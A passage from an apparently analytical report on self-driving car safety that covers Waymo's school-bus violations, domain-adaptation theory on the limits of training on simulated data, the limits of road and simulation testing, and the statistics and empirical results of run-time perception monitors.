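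The violations continued, and by 1 December the school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 20 in the school year (CBS News, *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*, 2025). By late January the count was 23 (Blad, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*, 2026). Federal investigators took up another Austin case from 25 March (Talk 1370, *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin*, 2026). NHTSA's inquiry of November 2026 is a recall query, which reviews whether a remedy was adequate.

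The remedy may have reduced violations even though most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after it. About nine weeks passed between mid-September and the remedy date of 17 November, and about 15 school weeks between then and the end of March. At a constant weekly rate, some 63% of the violations would fall after the remedy. If the remedy had prevented a third of those later violations, the share would still be 53%. Growth in the fleet's driving would raise both figures.

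Judging the remedy requires knowing the number of violations per encounter with a stopped bus. Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said in January that its cars safely navigated thousands of school-bus encounters a week, as Blad reports. At 3,000 a week, ten weeks without a violation would show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in 10,000. Waymo can make this calculation, but outsiders can't. NHTSA marked the total number of incidents as confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a blog post based on the agency's filing.

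The cause of one of the later incidents is partly known. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. The car sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past, according to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the NTSB, which investigates transport accidents in the United States. Five vehicles with human drivers also passed the bus.

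The November update changed what the car did once it was waiting for a school bus, but the update could not correct a person's wrong answer about whether the bus was signalling. If a developer saved such answers as labels, the next model would learn the mistake. The investigators have not yet determined the probable cause, and one incident does not explain the others.

The remaining incidents could have come from a gap in the remedy, a different fault with the same visible result, or more wrong answers from remote workers. The original explanation may also be incomplete. Atlanta's schools told Blad that they had recorded nine violations since May 2025, and if any of these happened before the August release, that release was not the only cause. NHTSA's query is meant to identify what led to the incidents after the remedy, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still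 running school bus stop signs* (2026).

Waymo says that it has made significant improvements and has had no citations since March 2026 (The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026)). Part of that period falls in the summer holidays, when school buses hardly run. A citation also depends on someone recording the violation, and in Austin the evidence came from cameras mounted on the buses.

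## Whether the gaps are unavoidable

Developers can shrink every kind of mismatch described so far, but none of their methods removes all of them. Calling the remaining gap "unavoidable" could mean any of three things:

- A gap is unavoidable in principle if no amount of money or skill would remove it. For example, a camera cannot record whether anyone is standing behind a parked van.
- A gap is unavoidable at any affordable cost if a method exists but nobody could pay for it at the necessary scale. Careful annotation of everything that a fleet records is an example.
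- A gap is unavoidable with present methods if nobody yet knows how to close it, but nothing rules out a solution. Simulated pedestrians who react to a car as real ones do may be an example.

Only a gap that is unavoidable in principle is sure to last. Costs fall and methods improve, so the faults of today's simulators are weak evidence about the faults simulators will have in 2035.

### The argument in four premises

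The case for a permanent gap runs as follows:

1. A simulator or data set represents only part of what affects driving.
2. The road keeps producing differences that matter.
3. No method can guarantee a low error rate under such differences from training data alone.
4. Testing cannot find all of them.

Therefore, some safety-relevant gap remains when the car is in use.

### What simulators and recordings leave out

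Aljalbout and colleagues conclude that no perfect simulator exists, because simulators rely on abstractions and approximations. Developers omit some details only to save effort. For example, an electric motor's torque depends on the battery's voltage, which drops under load and varies with the battery's age and temperature. Engineers could measure this dependence, but simulators rarely include it.

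Chaos is a more fundamental obstacle. In a chaotic process, tiny differences at the start grow until they dominate the result. Aljalbout and colleagues give turbulent air as an example, and the spray behind a lorry behaves similarly. If an error of size e₀ doubles every τ seconds, it reaches size E after

t = τ · log₂(E / e₀)

If the error in a droplet's position starts at 0.1 millimetres and doubles every tenth of a second, it reaches 10 centimetres after one second. Measuring the starting position ten times more precisely delays this by only a third of a second.

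Because of chaos, a simulator can never exactly reproduce a particular drive or cloud of spray. But a test seldom needs the path of each droplet. It needs a realistic amount of spray, which a simulator can get right on average, so chaos doesn't rule out simulating a realistic set of drives.

A recording of a driver braking cannot show what would have happened if the driver had swerved, and adding more cameras would not change this.

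The first premise is therefore true, but not every omission matters. Aljalbout and colleagues write that a simulator can't replicate reality exactly in practice, and doesn't need to for a system to work outside it.

### How often something new turns up

The second premise is supported by historical evidence, not by a theorem. The evidence includes the arrival of electric scooters and the flooded streets that trapped robotaxis in 2026.

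A developer can estimate how often its cars will meet something new. The statistician I. J. Good published a method in 1953 and credited it to Alan Turing. Suppose a fleet has logged n unusual events and staff have sorted them into kinds. If n₁ of the kinds have occurred exactly once, the chance that the next unusual event will be of a new kind is about

n₁ / n

If 10,000 unusual events include 300 kinds that have occurred only once, about 3% of future unusual events will be of kinds not seen before. The estimate depends on how broad each kind is, for instance whether an elephant in the road counts as its own kind or falls under animals in the road. It also assumes that the mix of things on the road stays the same, so it leaves out vehicles not yet invented.

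Many new events make no difference to safety because they call for the same response as familiar ones. A car should stop for an elephant for the same reason that it stops for a cow. The maker can also reduce surprises by narrowing the operational design domain. A shuttle that circles a private site at 15 km/h in dry weather will meet few. The case that surprises are unavoidable is much stronger for a robotaxi service that keeps entering new cities.

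### A bound on the error

Theorists study the third premise under the name of domain adaptation. Redko, Morvant and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory*, present a well-known result for models that answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether a frame shows a pedestrian. Leaving aside the error from finite samples, it is

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½d(S,T) + λ

The terms have these meanings:

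- S is the source, the distribution of the training data, and T is the target, the distribution of what the car meets on the road.
- h is the trained model. It belongs to a class H, which contains every model under consideration.
- ε_S(h) is the share of source examples that h gets wrong, and ε_T(h) is the share of target examples that it gets wrong.
- d(S,T) measures how differently the inputs are distributed. Any two models in H disagree on some inputs, which might make up 5% of the source and 15% of the target, a difference of 10 percentage points. The largest such difference for any pair of models is ½d(S,T).
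- λ is the lowest combined error, ε_S plus ε_T, that any single model in H can achieve.

The proof compares h with h*, the model that achieves λ:

1. On the road, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two models disagree. So ε_T(h) is at most ε_T(h*) plus their rate of disagreement on the road.
2. By the definition of d, that rate is at most ½d(S,T) higher than their rate of disagreement on the training data.
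3. On the training data, they can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so that rate is at most ε_S(h) + ε_S(h*).

Adding these up gives the bound, because ε_S(h*) + ε_T(h*) is λ.

Suppose a model is wrong on 2% of its training distribution, ½d is 10% and λ is 1%. Its error on the road is then at most 2 + 10 + 1 = 13%. Every step of the proof allows for the worst case, so the actual error could be much lower, even 2% or less if the unfamiliar frames happen to be easy. The bound also counts all errors equally, however dangerous they are.

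Developers can estimate ½d without labels by training a classifier to tell source frames from target frames. The type of classifier depends on H. If the best one mistakes 45% of the frames in each set for the other kind, then

½d = 1 − 0.45 − 0.45 = 0.10

Simulated camera images are often much easier to recognise as simulated. If the classifier misclassifies only 2% of each set, ½d is 0.96 and the bound rises to 99%, which is still valid but too loose to be useful.

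Estimating d from a finite number of frames adds a further term to the bound:

4 · √((2V · ln(2m) + ln(2/δ)) / m)

Here m is the number of unlabelled frames from each distribution, and 1 − δ is the confidence level. V is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension of H, the largest number of examples that models in H can label in every possible way. With a million frames from each distribution, 95% confidence and V = 1,000, which is small for a neural network, this term alone is 68%.

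Estimating λ also requires labels from the road, and Redko and colleagues describe it as the part of the bound that developers usually cannot estimate without them. A developer who has such labels for a random sample of frames can count the model's errors directly, so the bound is more useful for explaining which terms have to be small than for certifying a car.

### Why an unchanged rule is not enough

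Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that, in the setting they studied, no learning method can guarantee good performance on the target data unless both d and λ are small. In that setting, the learner receives labelled source examples and unlabelled target examples. A developer with labelled simulator data and unlabelled fleet recordings is in the same position.

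They considered three assumptions:

- The inputs are similarly distributed in the source and the target, so d is small.
- Some single model in H does well on both, so λ is small.
- The labelling rule is unchanged, meaning that P(y | x) is the same in both. Researchers call this covariate shift.

A small d and a small λ are enough together, but an unchanged labelling rule with only one of them is not. With either of those combinations, there are cases where the learner has at least a 50% chance of a target error of 50% or more, however much data it has. Random guessing on a yes-or-no question has an error rate of 50%.

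Ben-David and colleagues illustrate the failure with points on a line. In a driving version of their example, a model uses the brightness of the road surface to decide whether the road is under water. It can learn only a brightness threshold, classifying anything darker as water and anything brighter as dry. The simulator produces brightness levels 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11, all dry. The real road produces levels 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, all water.

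The inputs are similar, because any range of brightness contains at most one more level from one set than from the other, which makes ½d equal to 1/6. The labelling rule is also unchanged, since no brightness level has different labels in the two sets. But a model that always outputs "dry" makes no errors in simulation and is always wrong on the road.

The remaining term, λ, accounts for the failure. The best single threshold, between levels 0 and 1, classifies all six simulated levels correctly but only one of the six real ones, so λ is 5/6. The bound is therefore 0 + 1/6 + 5/6, or 100%, which equals the model's error. With finer brightness levels, d would approach zero and λ would approach 1.

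A more flexible model would not solve the problem. There could be a second road on which the same six real levels are all dry. The developer's data would be identical for both roads, because the real frames have no labels. Any prediction for a frame is correct on one road and wrong on the other, so the model's error rates on the two roads add up to 100% and at least one is 50% or more.

Learning can also fail when λ is small and the correct rule stays the same. Suppose every puddle in the training data is less than 10 centimetres deep and labelled "drive", and the car then meets water 30 centimetres deep. "Stop above 20 centimetres" and "stop above 40 centimetres" both fit the training data perfectly. One of these thresholds is correct at every depth, so λ is zero, but unlabelled pictures of deeper water don't show which one.

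Giving more weight to the training examples that most resemble the road is not a dependable remedy either. Ben-David and colleagues describe two tasks with indistinguishable training data, where reweighting greatly improves the result on one and ruins it on the other. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) adds that reweighting cannot be applied where the training data does not cover the conditions in which the system will be used, which is typical of problems with many variables.

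### What the theorems leave possible

These results concern worst cases. Ben-David and colleagues write that domain adaptation clearly works in practice, and real roads are not designed to make a learner fail. Brightness levels on real roads, for example, are extremely unlikely to alternate perfectly between wet and dry.

Developers also know things that are not in the training data. For example, an engineer who knows that 30 centimetres of moving water can carry a car away can choose between the two thresholds. Labelled road recordings help in the same way. In Redko and colleagues' analysis, the term for the difference between the distributions disappears once the developer has enough target labels to train on those alone.

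Unlabelled road data can also help, under stronger assumptions. *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David and Urner, 2012) describes settings in which most of the required examples can be unlabelled examples from the target domain. But even under very strong assumptions, the total number required grows without limit as the number of possible inputs grows.

The third premise therefore holds as worded, in large part because of the qualifier "from training data alone". It matters less where developers have outside knowledge or road labels, but they have neither for a situation that nobody has recorded or thought of.

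### What testing can miss

Proving through road testing that a system is safer than human drivers before it enters service would take too many miles to be practical. How much risk the tests miss depends on how that risk is spread among different faults.

Suppose a car has two faults, each of which causes a failure once in a million miles. The car fails once every 500,000 miles on average, and a test of 10 million miles will almost certainly expose both. Now suppose it has 200 faults, each of which causes a failure once in 100 million miles. The overall failure rate is the same, but the test will expose only about 19. Even if engineers repair all 19 perfectly, the car will fail about once every 550,000 miles.

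Simulation allows many more tests, but the number of combinations grows faster. Liu and Feng cite a standard result for a quantity about which testers know only that it changes gradually. If it depends on k variables, determining it to within an error of ε takes on the order of

(1/ε)ᵏ

evaluations. With ε = 0.1 and ten variables, that is 10 billion. A thousand computers that each run one test a second would need about four months. With 20 variables, they would need about 3 billion years.

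This is also a worst case, because testers usually know more. They may know, for instance, that the colour of a parked car rarely affects braking, so they can concentrate on the variables that matter. But if they wrongly leave out a variable, they can miss faults that depend on it.

A mathematical proof can cover infinitely many cases without testing each one. For example, engineers might prove that a car keeps enough distance to stop behind any vehicle that brakes at up to 8 m/s². The proof assumes that the vehicle ahead never brakes harder, that the sensors measure the gap correctly and that the tyres grip. Liu and Feng note that such assumptions are hard to design and verify and may vary with the scenario. A proof can rule out faults in the planner's logic, but its assumptions may still not match conditions on the road.

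### From "no guarantee" to "some gap remains"

Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion does not strictly follow. The premises about guarantees and testing concern what a developer can establish, and a car could be free of dangerous faults even if nobody could prove it.

Waymo issued recalls for faults around school buses, flooded roads and motorway construction zones after its cars had entered service. These recalls are good evidence that later systems will also have faults when they enter service, but they don't show how dangerous those faults will be.

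A gap may also be irrelevant to a particular decision. Suppose matched tests show that a simulator's stopping distances are wrong by at most 3 metres on dry roads at speeds up to 20 m/s. If the simulated car stops with 8 metres to spare under those conditions, the real one will also stop in time, so the simulator is accurate enough. If it stops with only 1 metre to spare, engineers need a track test. The 3-metre limit may not hold on wet roads, so engineers also have to check that the matched tests cover the conditions they are simulating.

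### Robotaxis and human drivers

Human drivers also meet situations they have never seen, and nobody expects them to prove they can handle every one. In GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, Jonathan Adkins, head of this association of American state road-safety offices, complains that people expected automated vehicles "to be flawless while quietly accepting a human driving record" with many deaths.

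He was responding to research from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in the same areas and years, using crash reports that companies filed with the federal government from 2021 to 2024.

Companies had to report even trivial scrapes, whereas human drivers often report nothing. The researchers therefore read each crash description and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police. Of 736 crashes on public roads with the automation engaged, 22% met this standard. Waymo's cars had 64 of these in about 50 million miles of driving without a human supervisor. The data on human drivers covered about 222 billion miles.

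IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives the results by city:

| City | Waymo's crash rate per mile compared with human drivers |
|---|---|
| Phoenix | 76% lower |
| Los Angeles | 71% lower |
| San Francisco | 35% lower |
| Austin | 4% higher |
| All four | 68% lower |

The Austin sample was small. Across the four cities, Waymo's cars had 81% fewer injury crashes per mile and 85% fewer crashes that involved no other vehicle. They ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often.

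Chance is unlikely to explain the overall difference. With 64 crashes, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction is roughly 59% to 75%, accounting only for random variation. The researchers' judgements add uncertainty, but they would have to have wrongly excluded about 136 driverless Waymo crashes for the crash rates to be equal. According to IIHS, about half of all crashes go unreported, so the police records make human drivers look safer than they are and understate the reduction.

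The analysis was independent, but the crash reports came from the companies and the driverless mileage came from Waymo. No other company published its mileage, so the result applies only to Waymo. The result also predates the floods and most of Waymo's expansion. Fifty million miles is far too few to compare death rates.

The IIHS figures for Waymo in these cities contradict Liu and Feng's 2022 claim that automated vehicles were still significantly less safe than human drivers. Rare events evidently did not stop Waymo from reducing ordinary crashes, many of which people cause by driving drunk, tired or inattentive.

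A fleet can have a low crash rate even if some gaps remain. At the human rate in the study, 50 million miles would have produced about 200 crashes. A fleet that has 64 over that distance is much safer overall, even if a few of them are crashes that almost any human would have avoided. Unlike human drivers, the cars in a fleet share software, so they can all have the same fault, as in Waymo's recall over flooded roads. The company can also repair every car with one update.

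### Which causes can be repaired

A repairable cause of a gap is one that a known remedy can remove with acceptable effort and expense. A reducible cause is one that more effort can shrink but never remove. An irreducible cause is missing information that nobody can obtain before the car has to act or the model has to be trained.

| Cause | Type | What can be done |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong wheelbase or steering limit in the simulator | Repairable | Measure the vehicle |
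| Boxes that match the wrong moment of a lidar sweep | Repairable, if the data include capture times | Correct for motion |
| Annotators who use different meanings of "cyclist" | Repairable | Write a clearer rule and relabel |
| Sensor noise, rain and fog | Reducible | Measure more conditions and improve the models |
| Tyre friction and wear | Reducible | Measure often and allow a margin |
| Unrealistic simulated road users | Reducible | Train on more recordings and test reactions |
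| Rare events missing from the data | Reducible | Collect, stage or simulate them |
| A person completely hidden by a van | Irreducible at that moment | Slow down or wait for a better view |
| A road layout that nobody has designed yet | Irreducible at the time of training | Update the system later |

Whether a gap can be repaired or only reduced can depend on the circumstances. Without the capture times, the lidar timing error can at best be reduced. Ambiguous labels can be repaired only where an unclear labeling rule caused the disagreement.

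An irreducible uncertainty does not have to lead to a crash. Suppose a car can't know whether a woman is about to step out from behind a van 8 metres ahead. With a friction coefficient of 0.8 and a brake delay of 150 milliseconds, the car needs 7.9 metres to stop from 10 m/s and 28.5 metres from 20 m/s. At 10 m/s, it can therefore avoid her without having predicted that she would appear, provided it detects her at once.

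### Why this does not prove that monitoring works

If some gap remains, developers have a reason to look for protection while the car is driving, but the gap alone doesn't show that a run-time monitor would provide it. Driving more slowly, leaving wider margins or excluding difficult roads also protects against unknown faults, without the car having to detect them.

A monitor may share the weaknesses of the system it checks. If both were trained on the same recordings, their training data lacks the same situations. Theorists have also proved limits on detecting unfamiliar inputs.

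False alarms also have a cost. Let p be the number of dangerous failures per mile without a monitor, r the share that the monitor prevents, and H the average harm of a failure. Let f be the number of false alarms per mile and C the average harm of each, for instance from an unnecessary stop in traffic. The monitor reduces harm only if

p · r · H > f · C

Suppose the car would fail once in a million miles without a monitor, and the monitor prevents half of these failures but raises a false alarm every 1,000 miles. Over a million miles, it prevents 0.5 failures on average and causes 1,000 needless interventions. The monitor therefore makes the car safer only if a needless intervention does less than 1/2,000 as much harm as a failure.

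A correct warning also has to lead to the right action. Waymo's car in San Antonio slowed for the flood water but still drove into it.

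## Detecting the gap while the car is driving

On the road, a run-time monitor doesn't have the labels that developers use to check a detector's outputs on test recordings, so it has to rely on indirect signs that an output may be wrong.

### What a monitor can check

Most monitors use one or more of four checks:

- An ODD check compares conditions such as position, speed, weather and time of day with the maker's limits.
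- A familiarity check compares the sensor data with the data on which the model trained. Researchers call data that differ too much out-of-distribution (OOD).
- A confidence check uses the probabilities that the model assigns to its own answers.
- An agreement check compares results that should match, such as those from the camera and the lidar, or from successive frames. If a pedestrian disappears for one frame and returns in the next, at least one of the outputs is probably wrong.

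*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) uses traffic signs to show how the operational design domain (ODD) differs from what a model has learned. For a car built for Europe, a Chinese sign is outside the ODD. A rare European sign is inside it, but may appear in too few training images for the model to learn it. The model may also fail to learn a common sign because developers chose the training settings that gave the best overall score. A familiarity check might flag the rare sign, but would not be expected to flag the common one because it appears often in the training data.

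Errors on familiar-looking scenes are the hardest to catch. Suppose the woman steps out from behind the van on a dry, sunny afternoon, on a street the fleet drives every day. Her grey coat matches the van, and the camera's detector reports no pedestrian. The ODD check passes because every condition is within the limits. The familiarity check passes because the training data contain thousands of similar streets. The confidence check has no score to evaluate because the detector drew no box for her. An agreement check can help, but only if the lidar or the next frame detects her.

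A car can also detect other road users and still drive wrongly. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) examines simulated crashes of DiffusionDrive, an end-to-end driving system. In 95.9% of the runs that ended in a collision, the system had detected the other road user. The researchers counted a road user as detected if the system found it at least half the time at distances of 5 to 35 metres. A monitor that checked only for strange or missed objects would probably not have raised an alarm in most of these runs.

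*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) argues that developers should judge a monitor by how many of the model's wrong outputs it rejects. A high score for recognising unfamiliar inputs can give a false impression of safety. Models handle many unfamiliar inputs correctly and usually get some of their own training examples wrong, as *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) points out.

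Some monitors check the model's internal activity instead. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes checking whether the features a model relies on are active, because an image can look valid and produce a confident output even when those features are inactive.

### Turning a score into an alarm

A familiarity check computes a score for each input, compares it with a threshold and raises an alarm if the score is higher. One common score is energy. A classifier produces a number for each class, called a logit, which is large when the evidence for that class is strong. With logits z₁ to z_K, the energy is

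E = −ln(e^(z₁) + e^(z₂) + … + e^(z_K))

The energy is low if at least one logit is large and high if none is. Here are two made-up images and a classifier with three classes:

| Image | Logits for pedestrian, cyclist, car | Confidence in "pedestrian" | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pedestrian | 8, 2, 1 | 99.7% | −8.0 |
| Unfamiliar shape | 2, −4, −5 | 99.7% | −2.0 |

Confidence depends only on the differences between the logits, which are the same for both images. Energy also depends on the size of the logits, so it differs between the two images. In *DriveOSS* (2026), a benchmark for unfamiliar objects in driving scenes, computing energy added only 0.25 milliseconds to the 85 milliseconds a lidar network took. Another common score is the distance between the model's internal features for the new image and the nearest features from the training data.

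Developers can set the threshold with the conformal method:

1. They collect n familiar frames that the model did not train on, and compute the energy of each.
2. They choose α, the share of familiar frames on which they will accept a false alarm.
3. They sort the n scores from lowest to highest. The threshold is the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
4. On the road, the monitor raises an alarm whenever the energy is above the threshold.

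With 9,999 frames and α = 0.1%, the threshold is the 9,990th-lowest score. A new frame of the same kind is equally likely to take any of the 10,000 places in the combined ranking. Only the top ten places are above the threshold, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 0.1%. This limit holds for any model and any score, however bad. If the threshold were −4.1, the unfamiliar shape in the table would raise an alarm and the ordinary pedestrian would not.

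The guarantee limits false alarms but not misses, so a monitor that never raised an alarm would satisfy it. To limit misses, developers need held-out examples of the events they want to catch. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) describes a method that takes the hardest such moment from each held-out run. In a new run, the monitor then detects every such moment with probability at least 1 − α. Developers could use this for known kinds of flood, but they have no held-out examples of a hazard that nobody has encountered.

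### What the guarantee assumes

The ranking argument works only if the new frame is exchangeable with the held-out ones, meaning that swapping them would not change any probabilities. Ten thousand consecutive frames from one drive are not exchangeable with a frame from another day's drive, because they share the same weather and streets. Taking one score from each of many separate drives is safer.

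Researchers can ensure exchangeability in an experiment by drawing the calibration and test data at random from the same collection. *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (2026) does this with Waymo's public motion recordings, using 1,066 scenarios to calibrate a conformal monitor and 567 to test it. For differences in region or weather, the paper points to more robust conformal methods. These typically allow for a shift up to a chosen size, so developers have to estimate in advance how different the new conditions will be.

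A car that moves to a new city has no such protection. Suppose the scores of familiar frames follow a normal distribution and the threshold is 3.09 standard deviations above the mean, which gives a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. If fog in the new city raises every score by one standard deviation, the false-alarm rate rises to 1.8%. With one check a second, the car would raise about 66 false alarms an hour instead of 3.6.

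A drop in scores is more dangerous than a rise, because the detector can miss hazards without any warning. If a replacement camera produces smoother images that lower every score, a hazard that used to exceed the threshold may now stay below it. Calibrating the threshold on simulated frames can cause either false alarms or missed hazards, because simulated and real frames may score differently even when they show the same street.

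Developers can recalibrate with recordings from supervised drives in the new city. This restores the guarantee for the conditions in those recordings, but not for conditions they lack, such as snow. The simulation gap and distribution shift are reasons to have a monitor, but they also weaken the guarantee on its alarms.

### Thousands of false alarms for each real one

Even a guarantee that holds may not be strict enough. Suppose a monitor checks once a second, a dangerous novelty occurs once in 1,000 hours of driving, and the false-alarm rate is 0.1%. A thousand hours contain 3.6 million checks, so the expected number of false alarms is

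3,600,000 × 0.001 = 3,600

If the monitor also catches the dangerous event, about one alarm in 3,600 is real. Each car raises a false alarm every 17 minutes on average, and 3,000 cars driving at once raise about 180 a minute. If every alarm made the car stop, the service would be unusable.

To reduce false alarms to one per real event, the developer would need a false-alarm rate of one in 3.6 million. The conformal method can guarantee that rate only with at least 3,599,999 held-out scores, because with fewer, the required rank exceeds the number of scores. If each score has to come from a separate drive, the developer would need about 3.6 million drives.

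Developers could require two alarms in a row. If false alarms were independent, the rate would fall from one in a thousand checks to one in a million, or about four false alarms in 1,000 hours. But successive frames resemble each other. If a false alarm has a 50% chance of recurring at the next check, the two-alarm rule still leaves about 1,800 false alarms in 1,000 hours. Waiting for the second alarm also adds a one-second delay, during which a car at 20 m/s covers 20 metres.

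The figures are illustrative, and a better score would change them. False alarms also do less harm if the car responds by saving a few seconds of data for the developers instead of braking.

### When a detector can learn to recognise the unfamiliar

Developers train a familiarity check on familiar data, usually without examples of the unfamiliar data it must reject. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, asked when this can work. They call the task learnable if, as the number of familiar examples grows, the detector's error approaches the lowest possible for a detector of its type, whatever unfamiliar data turn up. The domain-adaptation theorems instead concern whether the model's answers are right.

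A system generally cannot learn to detect unfamiliar data if that data overlaps with familiar data. For example, a fresh repair and a deep hole in the road can produce the same image of a dark patch. The best response depends on how often each occurs, which a developer who has recordings only of repairs cannot estimate.

Fang and colleagues proved that, for detectors of limited complexity, ruling out overlap doesn't solve the problem. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) extends the result to detectors of any kind.

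To see why, imagine a simplified case in which a single number between 0 and 1 describes each image, and a developer has a million familiar images. Either every number in the range is familiar, or only a trillion scattered numbers are familiar and everything between them is dangerous. A million examples look much the same in both cases. A detector that accepts the numbers between its examples misses every danger if the familiar numbers are scattered, while one that rejects them raises a false alarm for almost every image if every number is familiar.

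Garov and Chaudhuri worked out which further assumptions would make the task learnable:

| Assumption | Learnable? |
|---|---|
| Familiar and unfamiliar data do not overlap | Not in general |
| They are also more than a fixed distance apart | Yes |
| They do not overlap, and the probability density of one of them varies smoothly | Yes |
| They do not overlap, and the familiar data fill a region without dents or holes | Not with two or more features |
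| The same, and the familiar data also have a probability density | Yes |

"Yes" means that enough examples exist, though a developer may not be able to calculate how many. Garov and Chaudhuri show that a limit exists under either the fixed-distance or the smooth-density assumption if the familiar data also lie in a bounded region.

With a fixed distance τ, the detector accepts any input within τ of a training example and rejects everything else. Nothing that close can be unfamiliar, so the detector never accepts an unfamiliar input. Its false alarms become rarer as examples fill the familiar region, but filling the region may take too long. If there are 20 features and each has a range of 10τ, a grid with a spacing of τ has 10²⁰ cells.

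Fang and colleagues also proved that, for ordinary fully connected networks and data that do not overlap, the task is learnable exactly when the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet that condition, but the result is little help in practice because even a 10-by-10-pixel grey image with 256 brightness levels has about 10²⁴¹ possible versions.

Whether a real hazard lies far from the training data depends on the hazard and on the features the detector uses. An elephant probably looks very different from anything in the training data, but water 30 centimetres deep may look almost exactly like water 10 centimetres deep. Fang and colleagues consider detection achievable when unfamiliar images differ clearly in both content and style, but conclude that nobody should expect one method to work everywhere. Garov and Chaudhuri are more optimistic and suggest that existing detectors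 may work reasonably well because real data have some of the helpful properties in the table.

### Results on road recordings

Recent tests on real recordings show that current monitors fall far short of what a car needs. In *TRIM*, Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) monitored a lidar detector on nuScenes, a public collection of 20-second driving scenes. They counted a frame as a failure if the detector missed any road user in a corridor 50 metres long and 11 metres wide in front of the car. This happened in 918 of the 6,019 test frames, or 15%.

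Their monitor summarises the activity inside the detector with a few statistics, such as the average and maximum, and looks for patterns over four frames. They evaluated it by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher score than a randomly chosen good frame. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect monitor scores 1. The best version scored 0.704, compared with 0.686 for the same monitor using only single frames.

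The next table shows what an AUROC of 0.704 means in practice. The last column follows from the number of failures in the test.

| Failures caught | Good frames with a false alarm | Alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 24% | 27% |
| 80% | 50% | 22% |
| 95% | 76% | 18% |

Alarms on randomly chosen frames would be correct 15% of the time, so at the strictest setting the monitor is hardly better than chance. Failures were common, so the weak result comes from the score, which doesn't separate good frames from bad ones well enough. Yatbaz and colleagues present the monitor as a lightweight additional signal, not as a standalone safety mechanism.

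The detector's own confidence was worse than random guessing at identifying frames with a missed object, with an AUROC of 0.436. Yatbaz and colleagues suggest that these frames tend to contain more objects overall, and therefore at least one that the detector is very sure about.

Annotation errors can also affect such a monitor, because its training relies on human labels to identify which frames are failures. If both the annotators and the detector missed a half-hidden pedestrian, the frame counts as good.

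*Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (Advani, Hogale and Kumar, 2026) tested whether a monitor needs access to a model's internals. It studied LaneSegNet, which maps lanes from camera images, and VAD, an end-to-end planner. LaneSegNet was counted as failing when the lanes it found were off by more than half a metre on average. Familiarity scores predicted these failures with an AUROC of at most 0.729. Monitors trained on examples of failure reached 0.780 using LaneSegNet's internal features and 0.825 using only its finished map.

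The planner gave a similar result. A monitor using VAD's internal features predicted large departures from the human driver's path with an AUROC of 0.868, while one using only the car's motion, the route command and the planned path reached 0.924. Adding the internal features produced no clear improvement in either case. Because the planned path also helps define the failure, Advani and colleagues repeated the test with other failures, such as coming too close to another road user, and again found no clear gain.

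The two monitors predict different things, so the AUROC of 0.924 is not directly comparable with TRIM's 0.704. A planned path that departs from the human's may be safe, and predicting such a departure is weak evidence of whether the car has overlooked a pedestrian.

Outside driving, *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) compared a detector's internal features with those of a large general-purpose vision model. On everyday photographs, rejecting the images where the two disagreed raised the share of people found in the remaining images from 64.3% to 84.5%, at a false-positive rate of 5%. A car that rejected an image would still have to drive through the scene.

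Real data are scarce for objects entirely new to the model, which none of these results cover. Nekrasov, Burdorf and colleagues (2025), in *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)*, released lidar and camera recordings of unexpected objects on roads, to their knowledge the first public set with detailed three-dimensional labels. Mosco, Fusaro and Pretto (2026), in *Learning to Identify Out-of-Distribution Objects for 3D LiDAR Anomaly Segmentation*, argue that the only public lidar set of this kind has simple scenes and few unusual objects. They added data sets that mix real and synthetic material. A monitor tested on these may partly recognise the synthetic objects by their rendering, so it could score lower on real debris.

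### Combining several checks

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, measured how much different checks add to one another. Their example is an aviation network that finds the runway in synthetic images of a landing. It made an error on 20.2% of 2,212 test images. The table shows each check's effect as a share of all images.

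| Check | Errors caught | Correct outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| ODD (position and attitude of the aircraft) | 4.6% | 15.9% |
| Familiarity (brightness, saturation and similar properties) | 4.1% | 15.0% |
| Features inside the network | 4.0% | 6.6% |
| All three | 9.7% | 31.1% |

The checks mostly caught different errors, so together they found nearly half. But they also wrongly rejected almost a third of all images, and only about one rejection in four was correct. Dario and colleagues consider this too many false rejections for safety-critical systems.

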